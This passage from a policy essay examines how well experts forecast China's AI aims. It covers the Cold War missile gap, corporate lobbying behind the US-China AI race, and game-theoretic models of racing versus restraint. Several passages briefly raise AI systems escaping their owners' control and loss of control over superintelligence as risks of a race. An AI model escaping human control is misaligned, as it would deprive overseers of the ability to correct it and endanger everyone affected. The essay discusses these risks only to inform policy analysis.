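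The interview also misnames the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which is a different laboratory. A specialist in Chinese institutions would catch this mistake. Only the institute exists specifically to pursue general AI, so the mix-up could mislead someone counting Chinese AGI projects.

Dialogues between scientists have a similar bias. Chinese scientists who attend must be willing to talk to foreigners about catastrophic risk, and they usually need their employer's permission. They are probably more worried about AI than colleagues who don't attend, so their statements show that some Chinese scientists are worried, but not how many.

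Open Philanthropy paid for much of the English-language research on China and AI, and helped pay for two of the studies of expert forecasting discussed below. Its funding helped decide which questions researchers had time to ask, but there is no sign that it influenced the two studies' conclusions, since one found an advantage for specialists and the other found little evidence either way.

### How well political experts forecast

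Tetlock published the best-known test of expert forecasts in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Over about twenty years he collected 82,361 predictions from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics, according to the Journal of Accountancy. *The Limits of Expertise* notes that the forecasters included area-studies scholars, think-tank analysts and officials with access to secret material.

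Collins describes the design of Tetlock's study in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping its position or growing stronger, and the expert said how likely each was. Tetlock measured calibration (for example, whether events given a 10 per cent chance happened about 10 per cent of the time) and discrimination (whether experts gave high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that didn't).

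The experts barely beat a strategy of giving each outcome a one-third chance. They did no better in their own fields than outside them, and they did worse than simple rules that projected the recent past forward. When they were 90 per cent sure of something, it happened only about 70 per cent of the time.

Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, so the common summary that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts goes too far. The economist Bryan Caplan has also objected that the three options already excluded absurd answers, which made random guessing look better than it would in real life. The book therefore gives no reason to prefer an uninformed opinion about China to a specialist's, but it does cast doubt on whether a China specialist will forecast Beijing's decisions better than an informed political analyst from another field.

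How people thought mattered more than what they specialised in. Tetlock called those who drew on many ideas "foxes" and those who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs". After a surprise, foxes changed their estimates by about 59 per cent of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19 per cent. An analyst who sees every Chinese policy as a bid for world domination risks making the hedgehogs' mistake, and so does one who sees every new model as proof that AGI is near.

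Another of Tetlock's exercises is a reason for caution about detailed scenarios such as AI 2027. He asked some experts how likely each of many separate routes was by which Quebec might leave Canada or stay. Each expert's probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58, and those of the foxes averaged 2.09. Imagining the steps towards each outcome had made too many outcomes seem likely.

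Later research found a topic on which specialists do have an advantage. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

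| Topic | Specialists' average score | Other forecasters' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries would become declared nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Which borders would change or regions secede | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists were clearly better, but the small difference on borders could easily be due to chance. There were only 15 nuclear specialists over the two years and nine border specialists, but the results still suggest how to divide questions about Chinese AI. The question of whether China can make advanced chips by a certain date is a little like questions about nuclear proliferation, because it depends on slow technical work and factories that outsiders can partly observe. Whether Xi would accept foreign inspectors in data centres depends on a few people's decisions, so specialists may have less of an advantage on that question.

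The case for replacing specialists with skilled generalists is also weaker than many people think. A team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions, which an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015 (AI Impacts, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). Many people came to believe that the team's best members, called superforecasters, had beaten intelligence analysts by 30 per cent. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) traces this claim to a study that never compared those two groups directly. The study had used a sophisticated formula to combine thousands of people's forecasts. When forecasters and analysts both used prediction markets, they did about equally well.

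### When the question is about AI

China specialists may have the opposite weakness and know too little about AI. No survey has measured this, but some of their mistakes are consistent with it. The estimate that Chinese models were "years, not months" behind soon went out of date, as did Jeffrey Ding's joke that AGI is always two years away.

Other forecasters have made the same mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields about long-term dangers to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters.

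AI experts can also be too cautious in their forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reported that the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time. By that December, AI agents were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though "often" is a looser standard than 80 per cent. If people who study AI full-time can underestimate its progress, China specialists need more than an occasional briefing on it.

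China specialists' views of AI affect their forecasts about China. A specialist who expects AI to spread gradually, like the internet, may reasonably conclude that Beijing can accept being a few months behind. But if AI soon begins to do most AI research, a few months could matter a great deal, and China's leaders might abandon a policy that suited them before. A specialist who assumed gradual spread could then be wrong about what Beijing does next, even after reading every document correctly.

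After explaining that Chinese leaders don't treat each development as a step towards AGI, Matt Sheehan told Thompson, "It's not to say the safety people are wrong." He was describing what the leaders believe, and they could be mistaken. His account also implies that new evidence might change their minds, because they are not committed to a conclusion about AGI.

Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk told Thompson, in what he called a "hot take", that people building AI in the West have been deeply shaped by science fiction they read when young, such as the novels of Iain M. Banks. He may be right, but this is a claim about Westerners, and it doesn't show whether their fears are justified, since a person can get a correct idea from a novel.

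### What joint work would look like

Many of the most important questions are partly about AI and partly about China. AI researchers and China specialists should answer these together, so that neither has to guess about the other's field. For example, an AI researcher can estimate when a model might start improving itself, and a China specialist can estimate how the Politburo would react if one did.

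Forecasters have already tried similar arrangements. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical developments in AI. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely a nuclear catastrophe was by 2045, why they thought so, and how much particular policies would change that likelihood. A study of China and AI could use both methods.

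| Question | The China specialist's part | The AI specialist's part |
|---|---|---|
| Will the 2027 Party Congress report make AGI a goal? | Which wording would count, and who could get it into the report | What AI will be able to do while the leaders are drafting it |
| Will China require a loss-of-control test before release by the end of 2028? | How fast official advice becomes a binding rule | Whether anyone will have a reliable test by then |
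| Would China accept an inspected limit on training? | Who would have to agree, and what they would want in return | What inspectors could detect |

The group should include specialists who disagree with one another, such as Hannas and Kyle Chan. Tetlock and colleagues recommend adversarial collaboration, in which rival camps agree in advance on what would count against each of them and then stake their reputations on the outcome. For the question about the Party Congress, the specialists would have to decide before 2027 whether *tongyong rengong zhineng* on its own counts as AGI, so that neither side could translate the report to suit its forecast.

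## How wrong beliefs about a rival feed a race

A wrong claim about China does little harm until somebody acts on it. The people who bring such a claim to a government often stand to gain contracts, votes or looser rules from it. If the government then builds weapons or restricts trade, China responds, and anyone who believed the claim takes the response as proof. But a country that had never meant to race might have responded the same way.

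Writers on AI often use the "missile gap" to illustrate how wrong beliefs about a rival feed a race. This was the American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The podcast Your Undivided Attention, for instance, listed reading on the missile gap alongside an episode in which Matt Sheehan of Carnegie and the analyst Selina Xu discussed whether the AI race is real.

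### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. A month later a panel of government advisers gave President Eisenhower a secret study now known as the Gaither Report (Security Resources Panel, 1957). Eisenhower had asked mainly how to protect civilians from a nuclear attack, but the panel also judged that the Soviets had "probably surpassed us" in developing intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). It recommended expanding the first American ICBM force from the planned 80 missiles to 600, and proposed $44 billion of extra spending over five years, when the annual defence budget was $38 billion.

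The panel admitted that it had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities. It also wrote that it had found no evidence "to refute the conclusion" that Soviet aims were expansionist. It therefore assumed the worst and put the burden of proof on anyone who disagreed.

American intelligence agencies then tried to forecast how many ICBMs the Soviets would have.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963 |
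|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 | No figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | No figure |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy 50, CIA 150, Air Force 200 | Army and Navy 200, CIA 400, Air Force 700 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (Air Force about 50) | 75–125 (Air Force about 250) |

The agencies' separate figures for 1960 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (May 1961). The true number in 1961 was four, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*.

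Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, reviewed the mistake in 1968 in a paper preserved in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The Americans could monitor Soviet test firings well, but they couldn't see into the factories or search enough of the country for launch sites. Analysts therefore reasoned from what the Soviets were able to build and how useful ICBMs seemed for Soviet strategy. They decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean a lack of missiles. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, wrote in a draft of early 1961 that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers because the evidence was so poor. They included numbers because the threat was too important to leave out.

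The August 1960 estimate, which the State Department later published as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, records the agencies' disagreements. The agencies still could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range. The Army's intelligence chief argued that this was significant evidence and that ignoring it led to overestimates. The Air Force's intelligence chief, whose figures were the highest, did not believe that Soviet leaders would be content with deterring an attack. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately than the Americans did. They did worse on medium-range missiles, which the Americans got about right.

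In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, former American diplomat Greg Thielmann writes that high estimates of Soviet missile numbers helped the Air Force as an institution and the Democrats in the 1960 election, though he finds it hard to be sure of anyone's motives. In October 1960 the Democratic candidate, John F. Kennedy, told television interviewers that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power.

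By September 1961, reconnaissance satellites had helped give US intelligence agencies good coverage of more than half the areas where Soviet ICBMs were most likely to be. The new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), concluded that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs while they developed a better one.

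### What the United States built

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, discovered within weeks of taking office that the missile gap was in America's favour. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled that the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300.

The discovery did not stop the American build-up. In September 1961, the month of the new estimate, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* set out a plan for 900 of the new Minuteman ICBMs by 1967, on top of 231 older ones. Before Sputnik, Eisenhower had thought 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough. Kennedy's science adviser thought about ten times that many would deter an attack, while the general in charge of the bomber force wanted 10,000 Minutemen. Many members of Congress, who didn't know the gap was a myth, also wanted a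 large force, and McNamara settled on 1,000.

By 1968 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had 858, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Some of the Soviet increase may have been a response to the American one, but the Soviets were already developing their second generation of ICBMs in about 1958, and American analysts believed in 1961 that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers in any case. The Soviet reaction is therefore the least certain part of the story, although people who retell the story as a warning usually rely on that reaction.

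### Where the comparison with AI fails

Satellite photographs could settle the argument about missiles because missiles stand in particular places and people can count them. AI "escapes easy counting", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). In one respect outsiders now know more than the CIA did, because they can test a Chinese model on the day it comes out. But satellites can't reveal unreleased models or a leader's intentions, and the dispute over China is mostly about intentions.

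The missile gap illustrates only the danger of overestimating a rival. Someone who learned from it to distrust every warning about a rival would have dismissed DeepSeek in 2024.

Only governments bought ICBMs, so a government that stopped believing in the missile gap could, in principle, have stopped buying them. American AI companies, however, compete with one another for customers and investors, and they would keep doing so even if everyone in Washington stopped worrying about China.

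AI also differs from missiles in that it already helps to build its successors. A small lead might therefore grow, which makes the fear of falling behind more reasonable than it was in 1960. A needless race is more dangerous too, because an AI system, unlike a missile in a silo, might escape its owner's control.

### The "dangerous fiction" argument

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the Wire China essay on China's AI aims, made the best-known case that the AI race rests on a false belief. He calls the race for lasting dominance through superintelligence "the most dangerous fiction". He thinks this fiction is dangerous because it could come true if enough people act on it. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China's part in such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

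*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his account of what believers in the race assume, including that AI can speed up AI research and that a leader could eventually keep its advantage for good. He grants that such a lasting advantage is plausible at some point, but disputes that China is already competing for it.

Rendall and colleagues broadly agree with him. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they doubt that even the US has raced consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced H200 chips to China. The sources they cite on China's aims predate the July 2026 leak of minutes from DeepSeek's investor meeting.

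Those minutes make "almost entirely" harder to defend. Liang Wenfeng told his investors that he wanted AGI, and the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu wrote of a cruel arms race. Neither man was working for an American lobby. But Liu meant a race between companies, and Liang expected the United States to stay ahead for now. Neither described a Chinese bid to dominate the world, so the narrower claim about dominance has held up better.

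### How companies brought the race to Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the fullest account of the lobbying. Much of it is based on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view.

In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that he was making a sales pitch. The AI plan that China's State Council issued in 2017 contained no instruction to build AGI.

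Other companies used China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 comments on the government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on training data.

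It is harder to show that these arguments changed policy. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but he said he did so because it singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws warned of losing to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it never became law.

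Transformer traces the chip controls of October 2022 partly to officials who had worked at CSET, among them Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in the Cairo Review, describes how a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI became a policy of slowing China down. People who feared an AI catastrophe therefore helped bring the race into US policy, and some of them had nothing to sell, so corporate greed doesn't explain the controls either. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET.

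Companies also disagree about how to respond to the rivalry with China. Anthropic wants to keep American chips out of China, while Nvidia wants to sell them there. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Both sides present their policy as the way to win. Their disagreement stems more from how close they think AGI is, and from what they sell, than from what they know about the Chinese government.

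When a lobbyist profits from a claim, that is a good reason to check it, but the profit doesn't make the claim false. The Air Force gained from its missile estimates, but they were wrong because the missiles didn't exist.

### China's own reasons to compete

Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics can reply that the competition began before the rhetoric. By Transformer's own account, American fears of an AI race began after the State Council published its 2017 plan. The plan's drafters called AI a new focus of international competition and wrote that developed countries were treating it as a major strategy for competitiveness and national security. They too were acting on beliefs about their rivals, before most of the American lobbying had begun.

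China wanted to make its own chips long before the main American export controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before they began. Its leaders also want economic growth and machines to make up for a shrinking workforce, and they would want both even if no American had ever spoken of a race.

This reply is convincing about industrial competition but doesn't show that there is a race to superintelligence. OpenAI blurred the two when it warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". China's 2017 plan set the same year as its target for leading the world in AI, which a country could do with factory software and chatbots.

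### Evidence of Chinese reactions

American actions have changed some Chinese policies. The link is clearest where a Chinese authority acted soon afterwards and either named the American measure or targeted the United States.

| American step | Chinese response | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| New chip controls, 2 December 2024 | A ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Strong: it came the next day and singled out one country |
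| Lawmakers' calls to put location tracking in exported chips, 2025 | The CAC summoned Nvidia over the security of its H20 chip | Strong: the CAC cited the lawmakers' calls |
| Chip controls from October 2022 | A third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan in 2024, up from 204 billion for the second in 2019 | Moderate: the timing fits, but the second fund was also larger than the first |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Less room to argue for safety rules in China | Weak: one person's remark at a meeting |

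Beijing can respond to American statements alone, as it did in the Nvidia case, when Congress had not passed a tracking law. A commentary from the Australian university UTS (2025) predicted that China would push harder for self-sufficiency, and Beijing did later limit imports of a better Nvidia chip to protect its own chipmakers. Other responses were only verbal, such as Beijing's sharp protest when American regulators tightened rules on electronics-testing laboratories in China in April 2026 (Zhang, 2026).

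Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for China's main AI conference when the Action Plan came out. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Sacks reported that a Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark is plausible, and it describes the kind of harm that critics of race talk fear. But nobody has identified a Chinese safety rule that officials dropped or weakened because of the plan.

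Other accounts assume more than they document. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls drive a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly even over Taiwan. The mineral ban fits the claim about leverage, but the claim about Taiwan is a forecast. Phenomenal World (2025) considers the chip controls at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. This is hard to test without knowing how Chinese companies would have done without the controls. Xiao of Tsinghua University argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that race talk leads officials to see defensive measures as offensive, but gives no example of a Chinese decision that such talk changed.

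There is no public evidence that China's leaders adopted AGI as a goal because of American statements or export controls. The controls may even have discouraged them from doing so. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money, so it would make little sense for them to bet everything on scaling up computing power to reach AGI. The clearest report of an American development making a Chinese laboratory hurry is about DeepSeek, which raised money after Anthropic released a powerful model, apparently because it was alarmed by the model rather than by anything Americans had said.

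The documented reactions can still feed the race in Washington. A country that has lost access to a vital part will try to make its own, whether it wants superintelligence or cheaper cars. China's 2024 chip fund is about equally likely in either case, so it is very weak evidence of which is true. Someone who already thinks China wants to dominate the world through AI may nevertheless see the fund as confirmation.

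### Underestimating a rival

American analysts later made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet missile buildup. In March 1963, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* reported no sign of a Soviet attempt to match the United States in intercontinental weapons. A few years later, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* raised the forecast for mid-1970 from 500–800 Soviet ICBMs to as many as 1,100. By the end of 1970, the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

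The 1963 judgement may have been right when the analysts made it, since Soviet leaders could have changed their plans afterwards. But the low forecasts damaged the CIA's reputation and helped its critics. In 1976 the agency let Team B, a group of hawkish outsiders, write a rival assessment, and several of their estimates of Soviet weapons turned out to be much too high.

Biological weapons are a more serious example. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and both it and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments underestimated Soviet aims and did not learn how large the programme was until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Some of the programme's scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, a false belief that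 helped them justify their work.

A similar mistake about China would be dangerous if Beijing had a hidden programme to build superintelligence. American companies that trusted the sceptics might guard their models too loosely, and Washington might accept a limit on training that it had no way to check, much as the 1972 treaty had no inspectors.

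## Whether the case for racing holds whatever China intends

One argument for racing does not depend on China's aims. An American official could accept that nobody has shown China to be racing to superintelligence and still want to race. China may be hiding its intentions, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme, and they could change at any time. If coming second might be fatal, the official would say, the United States has to race against any country that might be racing. If that is right, nothing specialists could learn about China's aims would change what the United States should do.

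### The security dilemma

This is an old problem in the study of international relations. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) started from the fact that no authority above states can enforce their promises. A state that holds back does well if others also hold back, but may face disaster if they don't. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. For example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could cut Germany off from its trade and colonies.

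Jervis compared two games. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase the rabbit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, and does best if the other cooperates. People who argue for racing often assume that the United States and China are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they are in a Stag Hunt instead, each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

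Jervis would have agreed with the official that intentions can change, because leaders can't bind their successors. He also thought that the fear of being exploited is what most drives the security dilemma. A starving hunter, for example, may take the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. When Americans argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". They disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second, and knowing more about Soviet intentions would not have settled that.

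In the first footnote of *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It left out the case where neither did. Anyone who says that America must either win the AI race or lose it makes the same omission, because neither country might race.

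### A worked example

Let *p* be the chance that China shows restraint. Suppose the United States gets a payoff of 4 if both countries show restraint, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone shows restraint. The numbers are invented, but their order matches the Stag Hunt. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above 2/3. Even if two officials agree about everything except China, one who puts *p* at 80 per cent should choose restraint and one who puts it at 50 per cent should race.

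| Change to the payoffs | Value of restraint | Value of racing | Restraint is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4*p* | 2 + *p* | *p* is above 2/3 |
| Restraining alone pays 1.5 | 1.5 + 2.5*p* | 2 + *p* | *p* is above 1/3 |
| Restraining alone pays −10 | 14*p* − 10 | 2 + *p* | *p* is above 12/13 |
| Racing alone pays 5 | 4*p* | 2 + 3*p* | Never |
| Any race ends in catastrophe and pays everyone −5 | 9*p* − 5 | −5 | *p* is above 0 |

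China's intentions still matter when coming second is a disaster, represented here by a payoff of −10 for restraining alone. The official then has to be more than 92 per cent sure that China will hold back before doing the same. In practice this may mean racing regardless, since nobody outside China's leadership could be that sure.

If racing alone is worth 5 to the United States, China's intentions don't matter at all, because the United States gains more from winning than from mutual restraint. It would race even if it were certain that China would not. Someone who argues for racing on these grounds wants the gains from winning and can't claim to be acting only in self-defence.

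China's intentions also don't matter in the opposite case, where racing by anyone ends in catastrophe. Racing then gains nothing even if China races, and restraint is better if there is any chance that China will hold back.

Most people's beliefs fall between those two cases. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if all goes well, but any race, whether by one country or both, has a chance *r* of ending in catastrophe. If *r* is 10 per cent or less, racing is better at every *p*. Above that, restraint is better when *p* exceeds (2 − 2*r*) ÷ (1 + 8*r*). This threshold is about 62 per cent when *r* is 20 per cent, and 20 per cent when *r* is 50 per cent. How much an official needs to know about China therefore depends on how dangerous the official thinks AI is.

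### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

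A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 it would mind a rival's success as much as a disaster. Each team cuts its precautions until cutting them further would no longer pay. With a maximum capability of 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
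|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Only their own capability | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams have information about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak may gamble on cutting precautions, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to do the same. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When enmity is lower, though, it can be safer for all teams to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own. This result is about capabilities, so it gives no reason to remain ignorant of China's intentions.

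China's intentions still affect the model through enmity, because how bad a Chinese victory would be depends on what China's leaders would do with it. The official who wants to race whatever China intends has set aside the question of whether China would race, but still assumes the worst about how it would use a victory. Not relying on a winner's mercy may be sensible, but in the model, assuming the worst makes a disaster more likely because it leads teams to take more risks to avoid losing.

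Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, asked when two countries would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In their model, each country develops AGI at either a normal pace or a faster, riskier one, and if either chooses the faster pace, both lose an amount *c*. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and speeding up while a rival keeps to the normal pace raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent. That increase is worth 20 per cent of the difference between first and second place, or 1.6.

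If the cost *c* is below 1.6, both countries speed up whatever they expect of each other. If *c* is higher, the game becomes much like a Stag Hunt. Given their payoffs, each country then does better at the normal pace if the chance that its rival also keeps to it exceeds 1.6 ÷ *c*. That threshold is 40 per cent when *c* is 4 and 10 per cent when *c* is 16.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, which they list as a limitation of the model. If Washington puts *c* at 4 but Beijing puts it at 1, China will speed up no matter what America does, and Washington should expect that. American planners therefore need to know what Chinese leaders believe about the danger.

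In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because both sides still have future benefits to protect and time to punish cheating. An agreement would therefore be harder to sustain as AGI seemed closer. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models race games and finds that existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

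*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for one country being ahead in capability, which the worked example and the model by Abraham and colleagues do not. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and calculates how bad a loss of control would have to be before each side preferred to pause. The table uses the paper's formulas for a winner-takes-all contest with fairly little uncertainty, in which the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. The costs are multiples of the value of winning safely.

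| Country | Cost at which it pauses if its rival pauses | Cost at which it pauses if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal countries | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The leader | Any | 1.4 |
| The follower | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If a loss of control is twice as bad as winning safely is good, two equal countries would each pause only if the other did. If one country leads, it would pause even though the follower would race, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". This contradicts the claim that America can't slow down unless China does, because the leader is better off pausing whether or not the follower does.

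This result depends on the model's definition of a pause. In the model, a country that pauses takes every precaution but can still win, and the leader's chance of winning falls only from 88 to 62 per cent if the follower races. A real pause could last until the leader had lost its lead. The result is still useful because it shows that a country well ahead needs to know less about its rival's intentions than a country that is level with its rival.

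### "The Manhattan Trap"

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the case for racing and argue that these assumptions count against racing. The assumptions are that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, that governments know this, and that governments care most about survival.

On those assumptions, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. It might also try to steal the research, which would end America's lead if it worked. If the spying failed, the rival would have more reason to attack.

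A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be disastrous for its makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman think only a very sudden jump in ability could produce a decisive advantage, and such a jump would leave little time to develop ways to control the system. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have enormous power inside their own country, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

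They conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", their name for a game like the Stag Hunt. In their example, a country gets 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it cooperates alone. It should then cooperate if it sees more than a 1 in 9 chance that the other will. These payoffs illustrate their claim but don't support it, because the numbers aren't derived from anything. An official who is confident of controlling superintelligence and doesn't expect an attack may value winning the race at more than 10, which would make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

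Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a government that cares about survival would choose to build superintelligence. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds the system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But the 20 per cent is an estimate of what China wants and can do. If the estimate were 5 per cent, then by the same reasoning, America would wait.

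### Whether a lead could be decisive

Matt Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real, although he doubts the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. He was responding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who he said believes that a China with superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan's two views are compatible, because China and the United States might each gain from racing while the other holds back, even if the loser would survive.

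According to Katzke and Futerman, superintelligence would be decisive only if it defeated nuclear deterrence and improved military power suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or step in to stop it. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that it could defeat deterrence. As Rendall and colleagues summarise his argument, countermeasures could protect submarines and mobile missiles in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other sceptics argue that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production, or that spies would soon pass the advantage to the losing side.

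Rendall and colleagues reply that people trying to work out whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They are right that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, but the same argument would support almost any fear about superintelligence, so it can't show that this one is likely. They also argue that even a mistaken belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

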